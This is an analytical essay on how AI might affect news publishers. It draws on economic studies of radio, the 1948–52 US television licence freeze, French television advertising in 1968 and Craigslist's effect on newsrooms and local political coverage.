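Nielsen has been wary of the idea. In 2024 he wrote that seeing a lot of rubbish online "does not automatically make them value your content more", because people are sceptical of much existing news as well. By May 2026 he was somewhat more open to it. In *What's in it for me (as a member of the public)?*, a talk to news executives and AI specialists, Nielsen (2026) hypothesised that trust would matter more in distinguishing one outlet from another, since AI can mass-produce content but not relationships with readers. He also reported that, in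 his surveys with colleagues, people assumed news organisations already used AI a great deal, and more of them expected it to make news worse for them than better. Newspapers may therefore have to convince readers that their own content is not mass-produced by AI.

The public's distrust of AI may not last either. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Among people who used chatbots, 44% trusted news from them. People who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or using them may build trust. If use builds trust, publishers cannot count on distrust to protect them.

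### Gains for some and losses for others

On the third view, some publishers will adapt well and others will not, and technology companies will gain power over all of them. Much of the early evidence comes from Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany for Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), a Tow Center report dated 6 February. He found real productivity gains from transcription, data analysis and paywalls that adjust to the reader. But most of the useful applications were mundane, and AI "has often not proved to be a silver bullet", as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Housekeeper*. A month later, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2024), Simon discussed how unevenly newsrooms would benefit.

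Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024, three months after Simon's report came out, so its interviews could not capture the effect on visits to news sites. They are better evidence about work inside newsrooms. An expanded version, *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025), draws on 143 interviews at 34 leading publishers and describes the change as rationalisation, the sociologists' term for reorganising work to make it more efficient and predictable. Because these interviews were at leading publishers, assessing the prospects of small local papers requires other evidence.

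A national newspaper can spread the cost of its newsroom over more subscribers than a local one can. If a national newsroom costs 10 million a year and the paper has 500,000 subscribers, each has to contribute 20. A local newsroom that costs 500,000 and has 5,000 subscribers needs 100 from each. The national paper can lose casual visitors from Google and still have most of its income, while the local one may rely on those visitors for both advertising and new subscribers. Mierzejewska and colleagues saw a similar advantage of size in the advertising revenue of six American newspaper companies between 1994 and 2008, though six companies are too few to prove much.

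Fang calls the result a barbell. She expects money to collect at two ends of the market, among premium brands with loyal readers and among bulk suppliers of information with very thin margins. Most publishers are in the middle, which she expects to shrink. The big news agencies could do well at the bulk end. Nielsen (2026), in *Four different responses to public skepticism around AI in news*, describes one possible future in which AI companies pay a few agencies and major publishers large sums for news. So far publishers and AI companies have made only about 50 agreements, covering fewer than 2% of the world's large and medium-sized publishers.

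Local newspapers are a hard case for niche theory. Nobody else covers the town council, so their reporting overlaps with very little, and the theory suggests it should be safe. But advertising and the rest of the newspaper bundle used to pay for much of that reporting, and the bundle overlaps with almost everything online. Local reporting can therefore fail, even though it is distinctive, if too few people will pay for it.

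Even the most successful newspapers are not secure. In *why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, Sulzberger fears "a future with fewer and fewer journalists" doing original reporting, although the newspaper he publishes, the *New York Times*, has more digital subscribers than almost any other. He also wants AI companies to pay, so he has a financial interest in giving this warning. Still, the readers who pay for national newspapers may be among the first to use AI for news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day.

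Technology companies gain under all these outcomes because they supply newsrooms' tools and control much of the route to readers. Nieman Lab summed up Simon's finding as "a familiar power imbalance". A publisher that builds its work around one company's model has to accept that company's prices and terms, and the same company may be answering its readers' questions. The company also learns what people ask, which Fang considers the most valuable information of all, and a publisher whose reporting reaches readers through a chatbot may never learn this.

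These differences may not show up in national totals. If a national newspaper hires 60 reporters while 20 local papers lose three each, the total is unchanged. But the new reporters may cover a parliament that already has hundreds of journalists, while 20 towns lose their only court reporting.

### Five questions that divide the views

The three views disagree about five questions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

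1. Did incumbents keep reporting when earlier media arrived? For Riepl's law it is enough that newspapers went on appearing. The adaptation view needs more, namely that they kept finding new facts or that someone else took over the work.

2. Do AI answers replace visits to news sites? If people mostly ask chatbots things that they would never have looked up in a newspaper, publishers lose little. The uneven view predicts heavy losses for sites that live on search and light ones for sites with loyal readers.

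3. Does AI replace reporters, or only some of their tasks? The adaptation view needs publishers to put what they save back into reporting.

4. Will anyone pay for reporting that an AI system can repeat to everyone? Subscribers, AI companies, donors and governments are all candidates. A national newspaper could find enough money from one of them while a small town finds none.

5. Does the public end up better or worse informed? Fewer journalists need not mean a more ignorant public if AI helps people to understand budgets and court rulings that they could never follow before. But someone has to supply the facts, and Nielsen notes that public relations staff already outnumber reporters by 6.4 to 1 in the United States. They want their material in AI answers and will pay to get it there, while many publishers are blocking the crawlers.

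## What radio and television did to newspapers

Radio and television brought news into the home before a newspaper could print it. Newspapers survived both, and most stayed profitable for decades. It is harder to establish whether they kept finding new facts. Historians have documented the quarrel over radio well, but there is little good evidence of how radio affected newspapers. Economists have counted the stories that newspapers printed before and after television arrived.

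### From promoting radio to fighting it

American newspapers helped make radio popular. Jackaway (1995), in *Media at War*, describes how papers in the early 1920s printed diagrams for building a radio set, hired physics professors to answer readers' technical questions and devoted weekend magazine sections to the new hobby. Some of the larger papers bought stations and used them as advertising. Announcers read a short bulletin and told listeners to buy the paper for the full story. WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, was named for the paper's claim to be the "World's Greatest Newspaper". Estimates of how many newspapers had a station in 1922 range from 69 to more than 100, out of nearly 1,900.

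Most publishers could not afford a station, and many of them belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative news agency whose member papers shared their local news with one another. A small paper's story could therefore air on a larger member's station before the small paper's own edition went on sale. In 1922 the AP told its members not to broadcast its news. Its two rivals, United Press and the International News Service, did not have this problem because they gathered news themselves and sold it, and they gave stations free bulletins in return for a mention on air. On election night in 1924 the *Chicago Tribune* and 28 other papers, many of them AP members, broadcast United Press returns. The AP relaxed its rule the following spring.

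The Depression ended this truce. According to Jackaway, newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $800 million a year before the crash of October 1929 to $450 million in 1933. Radio's advertising revenue doubled from $40 million in 1929 to $80 million in 1932. Radio was also starting to beat newspapers to big stories. After the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby in March 1932, stations sent their publicity staff, many of them former newspaper reporters, to the family's estate and broadcast hundreds of bulletins in the first week. Print journalists complained that this coverage was careless and was cutting into newspaper sales.

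Before the presidential election of November 1932, United Press first offered the networks its returns for $1,000, then demanded half the cost of its election coverage. The AP unexpectedly offered its returns for free, and the networks ended up broadcasting results from all three agencies without paying. Small newspapers were furious. The AP polled its members, and over 70% of those who replied opposed giving news to the networks even on the most important occasions. In April 1933 the AP stopped supplying the networks and limited its members' stations to occasional unsponsored bulletins of thirty words. The other two agencies followed under pressure from their newspaper customers. The publishers' association also urged papers to print radio schedules only as paid advertisements.

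### An agreement that held only the networks

The networks responded by setting up their own news services in the summer of 1933, and that autumn CBS applied for places in the press galleries of Congress. So at first the boycott led radio to employ more reporters. But in November the networks asked the publishers for a settlement, and in December the two sides reached an agreement at the Biltmore Conference.

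*Newspapers*, a chapter of a report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, gives the terms of the agreement. The networks could broadcast two unsponsored five-minute news bulletins a day, late enough in the morning and evening not to hurt newspaper sales. Commentators could discuss the background to events but not present headlines. The publishers would keep printing radio schedules and would supply the bulletins, which told listeners to buy a newspaper for the details.

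The Press-Radio Bureau, which issued the bulletins, opened in March 1934. Two new suppliers of radio news, the Transradio Press Service and the Yankee News Service, opened the same month and ignored the restrictions, so independent stations could buy news instead of relying on the publishers' bulletins. Rather than lose these customers to the newcomers, United Press and the International News Service decided in April 1935 to sell to independent stations too. Edward Harris, who chaired the publishers' radio committee, tried to stop them in January 1936 and failed. The bureau closed in 1938, and the AP allowed sponsored newscasts of its news in 1939. Publishers had meanwhile sued several stations for broadcasting their news without permission.

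The publishers did not control the supply of news, so they could keep it off the air only if every supplier refused to sell. Each supplier could earn more by selling while the others refused. Publishers were also divided, because those who owned stations wanted radio news to succeed. As the decade went on, more newspapers bought into radio and shared its profits.

### What radio did to circulation and advertising

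Newspaper publishers disagreed about whether radio helped or hurt sales. Those with stations expected bulletins to send listeners out to buy a paper, which would make radio a complement. Those without stations thought that listeners who had heard the news would not pay to read it. Frank Miller, editor of the *South Bend Tribune*, remarked at the time that publishers' opinions depended on whether they owned a station. The claim that radio raised circulation therefore came largely from people with money in radio, and its critics also had interests to defend.

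*Newspapers* states that papers lost a significant audience to radio in the 1930s. Its circulation figures start in 1940, at 41.1 million copies a day, too late to confirm that loss.

The advertising figures are better, but the Depression confounds them. Newspapers' annual advertising revenue fell by about $350 million between 1929 and 1933, while radio's had risen by about $40 million by 1932. Even if all of radio's gain came from newspapers, it would explain only about a ninth of their loss. Radio probably mattered more later. *Newspapers* reports that in 1941, well after the worst of the slump, newspaper advertising revenue was still 28% below its 1929 level, and revenue from national advertisers was 42% below. Radio networks sold to national advertisers, so the larger loss there could mean that radio was taking the business. It could also mean that manufacturers cut their national campaigns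 more than local shops cut their advertising during the slump, and were slow to restore them.

To separate these explanations, we would need to compare towns that had radio with similar towns that did not. Neither Jackaway's history nor the FCC's figures include that comparison, so the causal evidence on radio is thin. There is even less evidence about its effect on original reporting. In 1944 the editor and writer Oswald Garrison Villard complained that newspapers were competing with radio by filling up with comics, recipes and romantic advice. That would fit Riepl's idea that an old medium finds new tasks, but it is only one critic's impression.

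### The freeze on television licences

Television reached large, rich cities first, and newspapers there differ from those elsewhere, so comparing towns with and without television would be misleading. A freeze on new television licences gave economists a better comparison. The FCC imposed it on 30 September 1948 because it had not worked out how to keep stations from interfering with one another. The more than 100 stations that already had licences could start or continue broadcasting, while over 700 other applicants had to wait. The FCC expected the freeze to last six months, but it lasted until 14 April 1952. By then the number of television sets Americans owned had grown from a quarter of a million to 17 million, and Denver and Austin still had no station.

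Many medium-sized cities were partway through getting licences when the freeze began, so which of them got television early was partly a matter of luck. Birmingham, Alabama, had a station from July 1949, while Mobile, in the same state, did not get one until January 1953.

To make use of this accident, Angelucci and colleagues collected circulation, prices and advertising rates for American dailies from 1944 to 1964 out of printed trade yearbooks, which gave them 1,963 newspapers. From the position, height and power of each transmitter they calculated which towns could receive a signal, allowing for hills. Their main comparison uses only newspapers in places that got television shortly before or after the freeze, 1,291 papers in all. They estimated the equation

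log yᵢₜ = α + σ·TVᵢₜ + β·Xᵢₜ + γₜ + δᵢ + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is an outcome such as the circulation of newspaper i in year t. TVᵢₜ is 1 if the newspaper's town could receive television that year and 0 if it could not. The term δᵢ removes lasting differences between newspapers, and γₜ removes changes that affected all of them in the same year, such as a recession. Xᵢₜ stands for the size of the town and the number of newspapers in it, and εᵢₜ for whatever remains. The number of interest is σ, which is roughly the percentage change that television caused. If σ is −0.031, circulation fell by about 3.1%.

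The figures for the two groups of newspapers moved together in the years before television, as difference-in-differences requires. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, though, if publishers who expected the freeze to end within months cut prices or content in advance.

### What television took from newspapers

Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson released the study as a working paper in February 2020, revised it in May 2021 and published it in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2024. The two working-paper versions give somewhat different estimates of what happened when television arrived.

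| Effect of television | February 2020 working paper | May 2021 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | −2.8% | −3.1% |
| Subscription price | −2.4% | −3.3% |
| Advertising rates | −1.6% | −2.0% |
| Volume of national advertising, all papers | −3.1% | −2.0%, not statistically significant |
| Volume of national advertising, evening papers | −5.0% | −3.9% |
| Newspapers in the content study | 103 | 102 |
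| All stories | fewer | −6.6% |
| Original local stories | fewer | −10.1% |
| National agency stories | fewer | −6.1%, not statistically significant |

The published article reaches the same broad conclusions: television hurt newspapers' readership and advertising, and newspapers cut content, especially local news.

Evening papers suffered almost all of the damage. They made up about four-fifths of American dailies, and they competed with television for the same hours, since few stations broadcast before noon at the time. In the 2021 estimates, evening papers' circulation fell by 3.4%, while that of morning papers did not change measurably.

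Television also affected some kinds of newspaper advertising more than others. Early television was mostly national, and companies advertised on it by sponsoring whole programmes. Procter & Gamble, the soap manufacturer, spent more than $11 million on network television in the first half of 1954. A local furniture shop had no comparable use for it, and the volume of local and classified advertising in newspapers did not fall. Television was therefore a substitute for newspapers among evening readers and national advertisers.

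Angelucci and colleagues chose evening newspapers with scanned archives and had people count the stories in issues from 1946 to 1955. The 2020 version of the paper used two issues a year from each newspaper, and the 2021 version used four. In the larger sample, a typical issue had 120 stories. About 61 were original local stories, meaning the newspaper had not taken them from a news agency, and 28 were national stories from the agencies. After television arrived, an issue had about eight fewer stories, and original local stories accounted for about six of the eight. The share of each page taken up by article text, measured by computer, also fell.

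Original local stories clearly declined, and this is the content study's firmest result. The evidence that local news shrank by a larger percentage than national news is weaker. National agency stories fell by an estimated 6.1%, but that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change or with a fall as large as the one in local stories. The 2020 version of the study concluded that stories of every kind had declined.

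A count of original local stories also does not measure original reporting, because it gives a report of a rigged contract and a notice of a church supper the same weight. A drop in the count therefore does not show whether editors cut reporting that mattered a great deal to the public or notices that mattered little.

### Why a national rival led to fewer local stories

Angelucci and colleagues use a model to explain why newspapers might respond to television by cutting local news, even though television carried almost none. They acknowledge that standard economic theory suggests newspapers would concentrate on local news, since a firm facing a new rival often does better by becoming more different from it.

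In the model, each reader has a taste for national news, u, which lies between 0 and 1. Local news is worth q_L + ½(1 − u) to that reader and national news is worth q_N + ½u, where q_L and q_N are the amounts of each in the newspaper. Someone who cares a great deal about one cares less about the other. Added together, the two come to

q_L + q_N + ½

and u has disappeared. As with the two invented readers who each valued the bundle at 8, a newspaper with no rival can charge everyone the full value. If it adds local reporting that each reader values at one cent, it can raise the price by one cent for everybody. It will pay for any reporting that costs less than one cent per reader.

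Now a television station arrives with national news only. Readers who care most about national news start to leave, and the newspaper has to lower its price to keep the others. In the model, if the station's national news is as good as the newspaper's whole bundle and advertisers do not pay more for a bigger audience, the newspaper keeps two-thirds of the readers. If it then adds local reporting worth one cent to each reader, it can raise the price by only a third of a cent, which brings in about 0.22 cents per person in the town. The better newspaper also wins back some readers, which is worth about another 0.22 cents. The reporting that used to earn one cent per person now earns about 0.44. If it costs 0.6 cents per person, the publisher would have paid for it before television came but will not afterwards, although readers value it just as much.

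By itself, this reasoning implies cuts to national news too, because the newspaper earns less from any improvement. Local news is more vulnerable because cutting it saves more. A newspaper paid a news agency a subscription and could then print as many of the agency's stories as it liked, so dropping one saved almost nothing, whereas dropping a local story saved a reporter's time.

The model simplifies by assuming that each person chooses either the newspaper or television, though many households had both, and that the station can charge its viewers. It also assumes that tastes for local and national news are exactly opposed. If they were not, the newspaper would gain less from bundling and so have less to lose, though competition would still reduce what it spends on news.

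Another study found that local papers responded differently when the *New York Times* expanded its distribution across the United States. They assigned a larger share of their journalists to local news, and their total readership did not fall. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the responses differed because television was a bigger shock. They also point out that a paper can raise its local share while employing fewer local reporters. A newspaper that goes from ten reporters, six on local news, to eight reporters, five on local news, has raised its local share from 60% to 62.5% but lost a local reporter. Still, the *New York Times* case suggests that a newspaper can move towards local work when a new competitor leaves its income largely intact.

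### What happened to voters

*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) uses the timing of television's arrival to estimate its effect on voting. It finds that television reduced turnout and accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total decline in American turnout since the 1950s. Gentzkow attributes this to people switching from newspapers and radio to a medium with less political coverage. As evidence, he shows that when television entered a market, people used newspapers and radio much less, and election surveys found that they knew less about politics.

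This effect looks large beside a 3% fall in circulation. One reason may be that circulation counts copies sold, so a household that kept its subscription but watched television instead of reading the paper would not lower the figure. Another reason, according to Angelucci and colleagues, is that people who kept reading found less local news in the paper. They also note that television reduced turnout in contests that attracted less national attention, but not in congressional elections held on the same day as a presidential one.

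Their own study of elections compares, for each county, the Democratic share of the vote for the House of Representatives with the Democratic share for president in years when both offices were on the ballot. A large gap means that many people chose a local candidate on grounds other than party. In the 2021 version, going from no television to full coverage of a county reduced the gap by about 2 percentage points. The gap in the median county was 6.8 points. The estimates for the Senate were similar in size but less certain, which is plausible because news agencies were more likely to cover a Senate race than a race in a single House district.

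The link to elections is a finding of the 2021 revision of the working paper, not the 2020 version. The revision describes it as a decline in split-ticket voting, where someone backs different parties for different offices, but county totals do not show how any one person voted. The published article describes closer agreement between parties' vote shares in the two contests, which is nearer to what the data measure. The county results also do not separate the effect of fewer local stories from the effect of watching more national news.

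### Small effects in a profitable industry

Any damage television did to journalism was arguably small and slow. A 3% fall in circulation is about 600 copies for an average-sized evening paper, and total circulation kept rising. According to *Newspapers*, American dailies sold 53.8 million copies a day in 1950, 58.9 million in 1960 and 62.8 million in 1985. Daily papers employed more journalists in 1989 than at any time in the previous thirty years. In the late 1990s newspaper companies still kept an average of 29 cents of each dollar of revenue as cash flow.

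Part of the answer is that the estimated 3% fall is only the effect of getting television somewhat earlier than a similar town, when many families had not yet bought a set. In some places, ownership rose from nothing to 70% of households within five years. Every newspaper in the main comparison faced television within a few years of the end of the freeze, which left no group without it. The long-run effect could be larger, but this design cannot measure it.

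Other comparisons by Angelucci and colleagues show how uncertain the estimate is. Instead of following the same newspapers over time, they matched each paper in a television town with papers in similar towns without television. Across all years, circulation was between a fifth and a third lower in the television towns. When they looked only at 1951 and also matched papers on their circulation before television, it was about 4% lower, which is close to their main estimate. The larger figures probably reflect differences between the towns that the matching missed.

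A small fall in revenue can also be a large fall in profit. The invented newspaper costs 10 million a year to produce and earns 8 million from advertisers and 3 million from readers, so its profit is 1 million. The 2021 estimates for evening papers imply that it would lose 6.4% of its income from readers, because it would sell fewer copies at a lower price. Its advertising income would fall by about 2.7% if every line of advertising sold at the same rate. The total loss would be about 0.4 million, which is less than 4% of its revenue but two-fifths of its profit, before any savings on paper and ink. Publishers who expected such losses had reason to cut costs, and local stories were expensive.

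The industry's later profits came partly from the disappearance of competitors, so they do not show that television did no harm. In 1920, 42.6% of American cities with a daily newspaper had at least two competing ones. By 2000 the figure was 1.4%. Television was not the main cause, since the share had already fallen to 12.7% by 1940. But *Newspapers* lists early-evening television news, along with changing factory hours and the move to the suburbs, among the reasons afternoon papers closed. The survivors could charge more, so a company could do very well even as its city went from two newsrooms to one. Between 1975 and 1990, newspapers' advertising rates rose by 253%, while consumer prices rose by 141%.

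Still, publishers chose to employ more journalists in the 1980s than in the 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the gloomiest reading. As long as local advertisers had few other ways to reach a whole city, a newspaper could lose evening readers and national sponsors and still pay for a large newsroom. On this evidence, the adaptation view is right about television's effect on outlets, revenue and jobs. It is less secure on original reporting, because newspapers cut local stories when television arrived, and the content counts stop in 1955. Angelucci and colleagues looked at ten of the same papers again on one Tuesday in March 2017. The papers averaged 95 stories, 50 of them original local ones, compared with 152 and 86 in the earlier period. The internet had also arrived by then, so the difference cannot be attributed to television.

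Television also took readers and national advertisers at the same time, so the American figures cannot show which loss made publishers cut local stories. France later provided a cleaner test of the effect of losing advertising when it allowed commercials on television channels that already competed with newspapers for readers.

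## What happened when advertising moved elsewhere

Economists have closely studied two cases in which newspapers lost advertisers to a rival that gave readers no new source of news. French state television began showing commercials in 1968 on channels that had been broadcasting for years. In the United States, the website Craigslist spread from city to city after 2000, offering free classified ads but no news. Both cases help show how losing advertising money affects a newsroom when readers have no new reason to leave.

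### Two minutes of commercials a day

In France, the state owned television and paid for most of it with a licence fee. By the mid-1960s its broadcasting agency, the ORTF, was badly short of money because it had to make more programmes and convert its second channel to colour. The government secretly decided in March 1965 to allow commercials, announced the decision in October 1967 and aired the first one a year later. Newspaper associations predicted that the press would lose 40% to 50% of its advertising revenue.

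The ORTF showed two minutes of advertising a day in 1968, and still only about twelve in 1971. Angelucci and Cagé (2017), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, argue that so few minutes could hardly have changed how people felt about television or newspapers. They also checked whether the ORTF had used the money to make better programmes, and found that the number of transmitters, the hours of news and the number of television journalists all followed their earlier trends around 1968. But advertisers paid heavily for the new slots. Between 1967 and 1968, the ORTF's advertising income rose by €82 million in 2014 prices, while that of the national newspapers fell by almost €50 million.

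Angelucci and Cagé compared national dailies, such as *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*, with local ones. National papers relied more on brand advertisers, who could now use television instead, while local shops had little use for a national channel. In a sample of nine newspapers, local advertisements made up 24% of the total in national papers and 44% in local ones. Local papers probably lost some advertising too, so the comparison is more likely to understate the effect than to exaggerate it.

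The data cover 12 national and 68 local newspapers from 1960 to 1974. Revenues and prices come from the returns that publishers had to send to the Ministry of Information. The number of journalists comes from the commission that issues press cards, a reliable source because no French media company could employ a journalist for more than three months without a card. Angelucci and Cagé also measured how much space went to advertising and to news in two weeks of issues from each year.

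Compared with local papers, the national papers' advertising revenue fell by 24% and their newsrooms shrank by 21%. They sold as much advertising space as before but at lower prices. Because the newsroom figure is relative, it need not mean that they dismissed a fifth of their journalists. If local newsrooms grew by 10% over the period, for example, a national newsroom of 100 would have shrunk to about 87. The price of a subscription fell by 11%, the price at the newsstand did not change, and total sales held steady.

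The French figures allow a rough estimate of how much a newsroom shrinks when income falls, which the forecasts about AI lack. Advertising brought in 47% of the average paper's revenue, and the national papers' income from sales fell by 13% because subscriptions were cheaper. With that mix, total income fell by about 18%, so newsrooms shrank roughly in proportion.

The evidence that newsrooms lost journalists is stronger than the evidence that subscription prices fell. When Angelucci and Cagé ended their data in 1971, before a third television channel opened, the loss of journalists was 15% and still statistically significant, but the fall in prices was not. The data on journalists cover only 11 national papers, although leaving out any one of them does not change the findings.

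National papers gave as much space to news as before, with fewer journalists. They could have done this by printing more agency copy, choosing subjects that take less work or spending less time on each story. Angelucci and Cagé did not classify the articles, so they infer a decline in journalism from the number of people producing it. The American Economic Association's *Newspapers and doing more with less* (2019) gives another possible reason for today's smaller staffs: digital tools have made journalists more productive. That explanation does not work for 1968, because television commercials gave French reporters no such tools. The version that Angelucci and Cagé (2019) published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* also concludes that the amount of labour-intensive journalism and the subscription price both fell.

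### Why cheaper advertising means fewer reporters

Suppose a newspaper could hire a reporter for 50,000 a year whose work would attract 300 more readers. Each reader pays 100 a year and brings in another 80 in advertising, so the reporter would bring in 54,000. If advertisers could reach the same people on television and advertising revenue per reader fell to 60, the reporter would bring in only 48,000. The publisher would no longer hire the reporter, although readers would pay as much for the work as before.

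Angelucci and Cagé turn this into a model that also covers the price of the newspaper. In simplified notation, the number of readers is

readers = g × (ε + q − p)

where q is the amount of journalism, p is what a reader pays, ε is how much people like the paper whatever its content, and g is how strongly readers respond to changes in journalism or price. If one more reader brings in an amount a from advertisers, a newspaper without rivals earns the most when

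q = g × (p + a) and p = ½ × (ε + q − a)

The equation for q generalizes the reporter example. When a falls, less journalism is worth paying for. In the equation for p, a lower a has two opposing effects. It raises the price because a publisher who earns less from advertisers has less reason to keep the paper cheap. Economists call this the waterbed effect, since pressing down on one side of a waterbed makes the other rise. But a lower a also reduces q, which lowers the price because people will not pay as much for a paper with less reporting.

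The model predicts that journalism falls when a falls, but whether the price rises or falls depends on g. Suppose, with ε as the unit of money, that a falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Journalism then falls by 7% whether g is 0.8 or 1.2, but the price rises by 2% if g is 0.8 and falls by 2% if g is 1.2.

The model fits the French data less well on readership. It implies that a newspaper with less journalism ends up with fewer readers, but French sales did not fall. Angelucci and Cagé suggest that cheaper subscriptions brought in new buyers. Subscribers also count as buyers on days when they don't read the paper, so steady sales could hide a loss of readers. Survey data for 38 newspapers suggest that the national papers' readers became less educated and less affluent.

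### Free classified ads, one county at a time

Craigslist began in San Francisco in 1995 and served only that area until 2000. It covered 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most ads were free to post. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, classified ads brought in 40% of American newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000, or about a third of their total revenue.

*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) uses the different years in which Craigslist reached each county to estimate its effect on more than 1,500 daily newspapers. Craigslist seems unlikely to have chosen places where newspapers were already failing, which would have made the comparison misleading. Its founder, Craig Newmark, cared so little about profit that eBay, a part-owner, sued him over it. Craigslist reached large, well-connected counties earlier, but after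 allowing for population and the quality of internet connections, the study found no link between the date of its arrival and the local paper's circulation or staff.

The study also separates newspapers by how much they had to lose. The researchers could not see each paper's classified revenue, so they looked up whether it employed a manager for classified ads in 2000. In a sample of 262 newspapers, those with such a manager gave about 35% more pages to classifieds than similar papers without one. The main equation is, in outline,

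outcome = β × C + θ × (C × M) + controls

where C is 1 once Craigslist has arrived in the newspaper's county and 0 before, and M is 1 if the paper had a classified manager. The controls are much like those in the television study, with the number of internet providers added. β is the effect on a paper without a classified manager, and θ is the additional effect on a paper with one. Since both kinds of paper faced the same spread of the internet, θ is the best estimate of what losing classified income did.

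For jobs, β was close to zero and θ was about −3. Newspapers that relied on classifieds therefore lost about three more jobs than the others, or 14% of the average of 21 jobs per paper. The average loss across all newspapers was about 6%. The job counts come from a trade yearbook that lists mainly managers and editors, so the study provides less evidence about ordinary reporters.

Among editors, the number covering politics fell most. After Craigslist arrived, newspapers with a classified manager had 0.15 fewer politics editors, a fall of about a quarter from the average of 0.63 per paper. The numbers of sports and entertainment editors did not change measurably. "Politics" here includes anyone with "city", "local" or "government" in their job title, so the loss may have affected local news generally.

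In *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, an article for Stanford's business school, Butts (2025) reports Martin's explanation that classified ads had paid for prestigious political coverage that was expensive and drew few readers. When the ad money went, executives cut that coverage first. The newspaper bundle had also put these stories in front of people who bought the paper for other reasons.

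### How the figures changed on publication

In 2021 Djourelova and colleagues searched the text of more than 800 newspapers for the names of members of Congress and candidates from each newspaper's state. Mentions fell by about 30% at newspapers that relied on classified ads. Mentions of the president and the parties' leaders in Congress did not change measurably. Their explanation, also given in the television study, was that news agencies could supply national stories.

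*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025), as published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, keeps most of the earlier version's findings. Newspapers that relied on classified ads lost managers, newsroom staff and political editors, covered politics less, and lost readers. The size of the fall in coverage looks different, though. Butts gives the published figure as an average drop of 12% in mentions of candidates in local congressional races.

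The 12% and 30% figures probably measure slightly different things. The 30% is the additional fall at newspapers that relied on classifieds. Across all newspapers, the 2021 estimates ranged from 3% to 10%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. So 12% is the better guide for a typical newspaper, and 30% applies at most to those that earned a lot from classifieds.

The published study also found similar declines in coverage of local, state and national politicians, according to Butts. That weakens the idea that newspapers kept covering national politics because agency stories were cheap. There was already a hint of this in the 2021 version, in which Djourelova and colleagues used software to sort the opening paragraphs of two million articles into ten topics. At papers reliant on classifieds, the weight of all four political topics fell. The topics on the presidency, Congress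 and foreign affairs fell by roughly a tenth, and the one on councils, mayors and boards fell by about 5%, though that estimate is less certain. The software did not separate local from national politics cleanly, but nothing in these figures suggests that editors cut only local coverage.

The largest fall came before primary elections. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them and depend more on what they have read about each one.

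### Readers who left and voters who knew less

After Craigslist arrived, circulation per person fell by about 4% at newspapers that relied on classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues conclude that most of the lost readers left because the paper contained less news, not because they no longer needed its classified ads. Around 2000, about a third of readers regularly looked at the classifieds, while 63% read the general news. The researchers used survey data from before Craigslist spread to predict, from age, income, education and similar facts, which kinds of people read each section. The decline came from people who were likely to read the news and unlikely to read the classifieds.

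The readers who left do not seem to have replaced the paper with other news. Surveys showed no clear increase in the use of national papers or of television, radio or online news. Browsing records for 100 news sites showed no increase either. The surveys could have missed small increases, but a full replacement would probably have shown up.

In the study's average county, the Republican share of the vote for president differed from the Republican share for the House or Senate by 11 percentage points. Where newspapers had relied on classifieds, this gap narrowed by about 1.4 points, or 13%, after Craigslist arrived. People there seem to have voted more by party and less by what they knew about each candidate. Television had a similar effect on American voting in the 1950s, although it also took readers from newspapers.

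Ideologically extreme candidates also did better. Djourelova and colleagues call a House candidate extreme if their pattern of campaign donations places them outside the middle half of the candidates who ran in 2000. By this loose definition, 74% of general elections already included at least one extreme candidate. In districts with reliant newspapers, Craigslist raised that figure by 7 points and extreme candidates' vote share by almost 6 points. Hall and Lim give this some independent support. They found that extreme candidates did worse where newspapers covered House races more, and that more coverage meant more information about candidates' positions.

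The evidence on turnout is weaker, and Djourelova and colleagues call it suggestive but not conclusive. Turnout may have fallen in presidential elections in places where newspapers relied on classifieds, but the estimates for House elections were smaller and not statistically significant, even though local coverage should matter more in those races. The people who stopped reading were mostly older, richer and better educated than average, and such people tend to vote even when they know less about the candidates.

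### Whether readers paid more

*Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2010) is an earlier study of Craigslist that focuses mainly on prices. It treats a newspaper as a three-sided market of readers, people who place classified ads, and businesses that buy display ads next to the articles. In the model, Craigslist leaves the newspaper with fewer classified customers, and the waterbed effect then raises the subscription price. Some readers cancel, and the smaller audience lowers what the paper can charge for display ads. Seamans and Zhu used the same kind of comparison between papers with and without someone in charge of classifieds, and found each of these changes in the data.

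The published version, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014), reports the same pattern and adds that the affected newspapers became more different from one another and less likely to put their articles online. Djourelova and colleagues (2021) write that Seamans and Zhu found higher display-ad rates, but both versions of the Seamans and Zhu study report lower ones.

The three studies disagree about subscription prices.

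| Study | Newsroom | Subscription price | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelucci and Cagé, France | −21% | −11% | no clear change |
| Djourelova and colleagues, Craigslist | −14% of listed jobs at reliant papers | no clear change | −4% at reliant papers |
| Seamans and Zhu, Craigslist | not studied | rose | fell |

France and the United States could differ because, as the French model suggests, readers in the two countries may respond differently to a thinner newspaper. That cannot explain why two studies of Craigslist differ. Djourelova and colleagues point to their more complete data, which cover all newspapers from 1995 to 2010, and to how they measured reliance on classifieds. Seamans and Zhu recorded whether a newspaper had a classified manager in each year, whereas Djourelova and colleagues used only the year 2000. A paper that lost its classified ads might dismiss its classified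 manager, and Seamans and Zhu would then count it among the papers with little to lose. Fixing the groups in advance avoids this problem, so Djourelova and colleagues' finding of no price increase seems more reliable.

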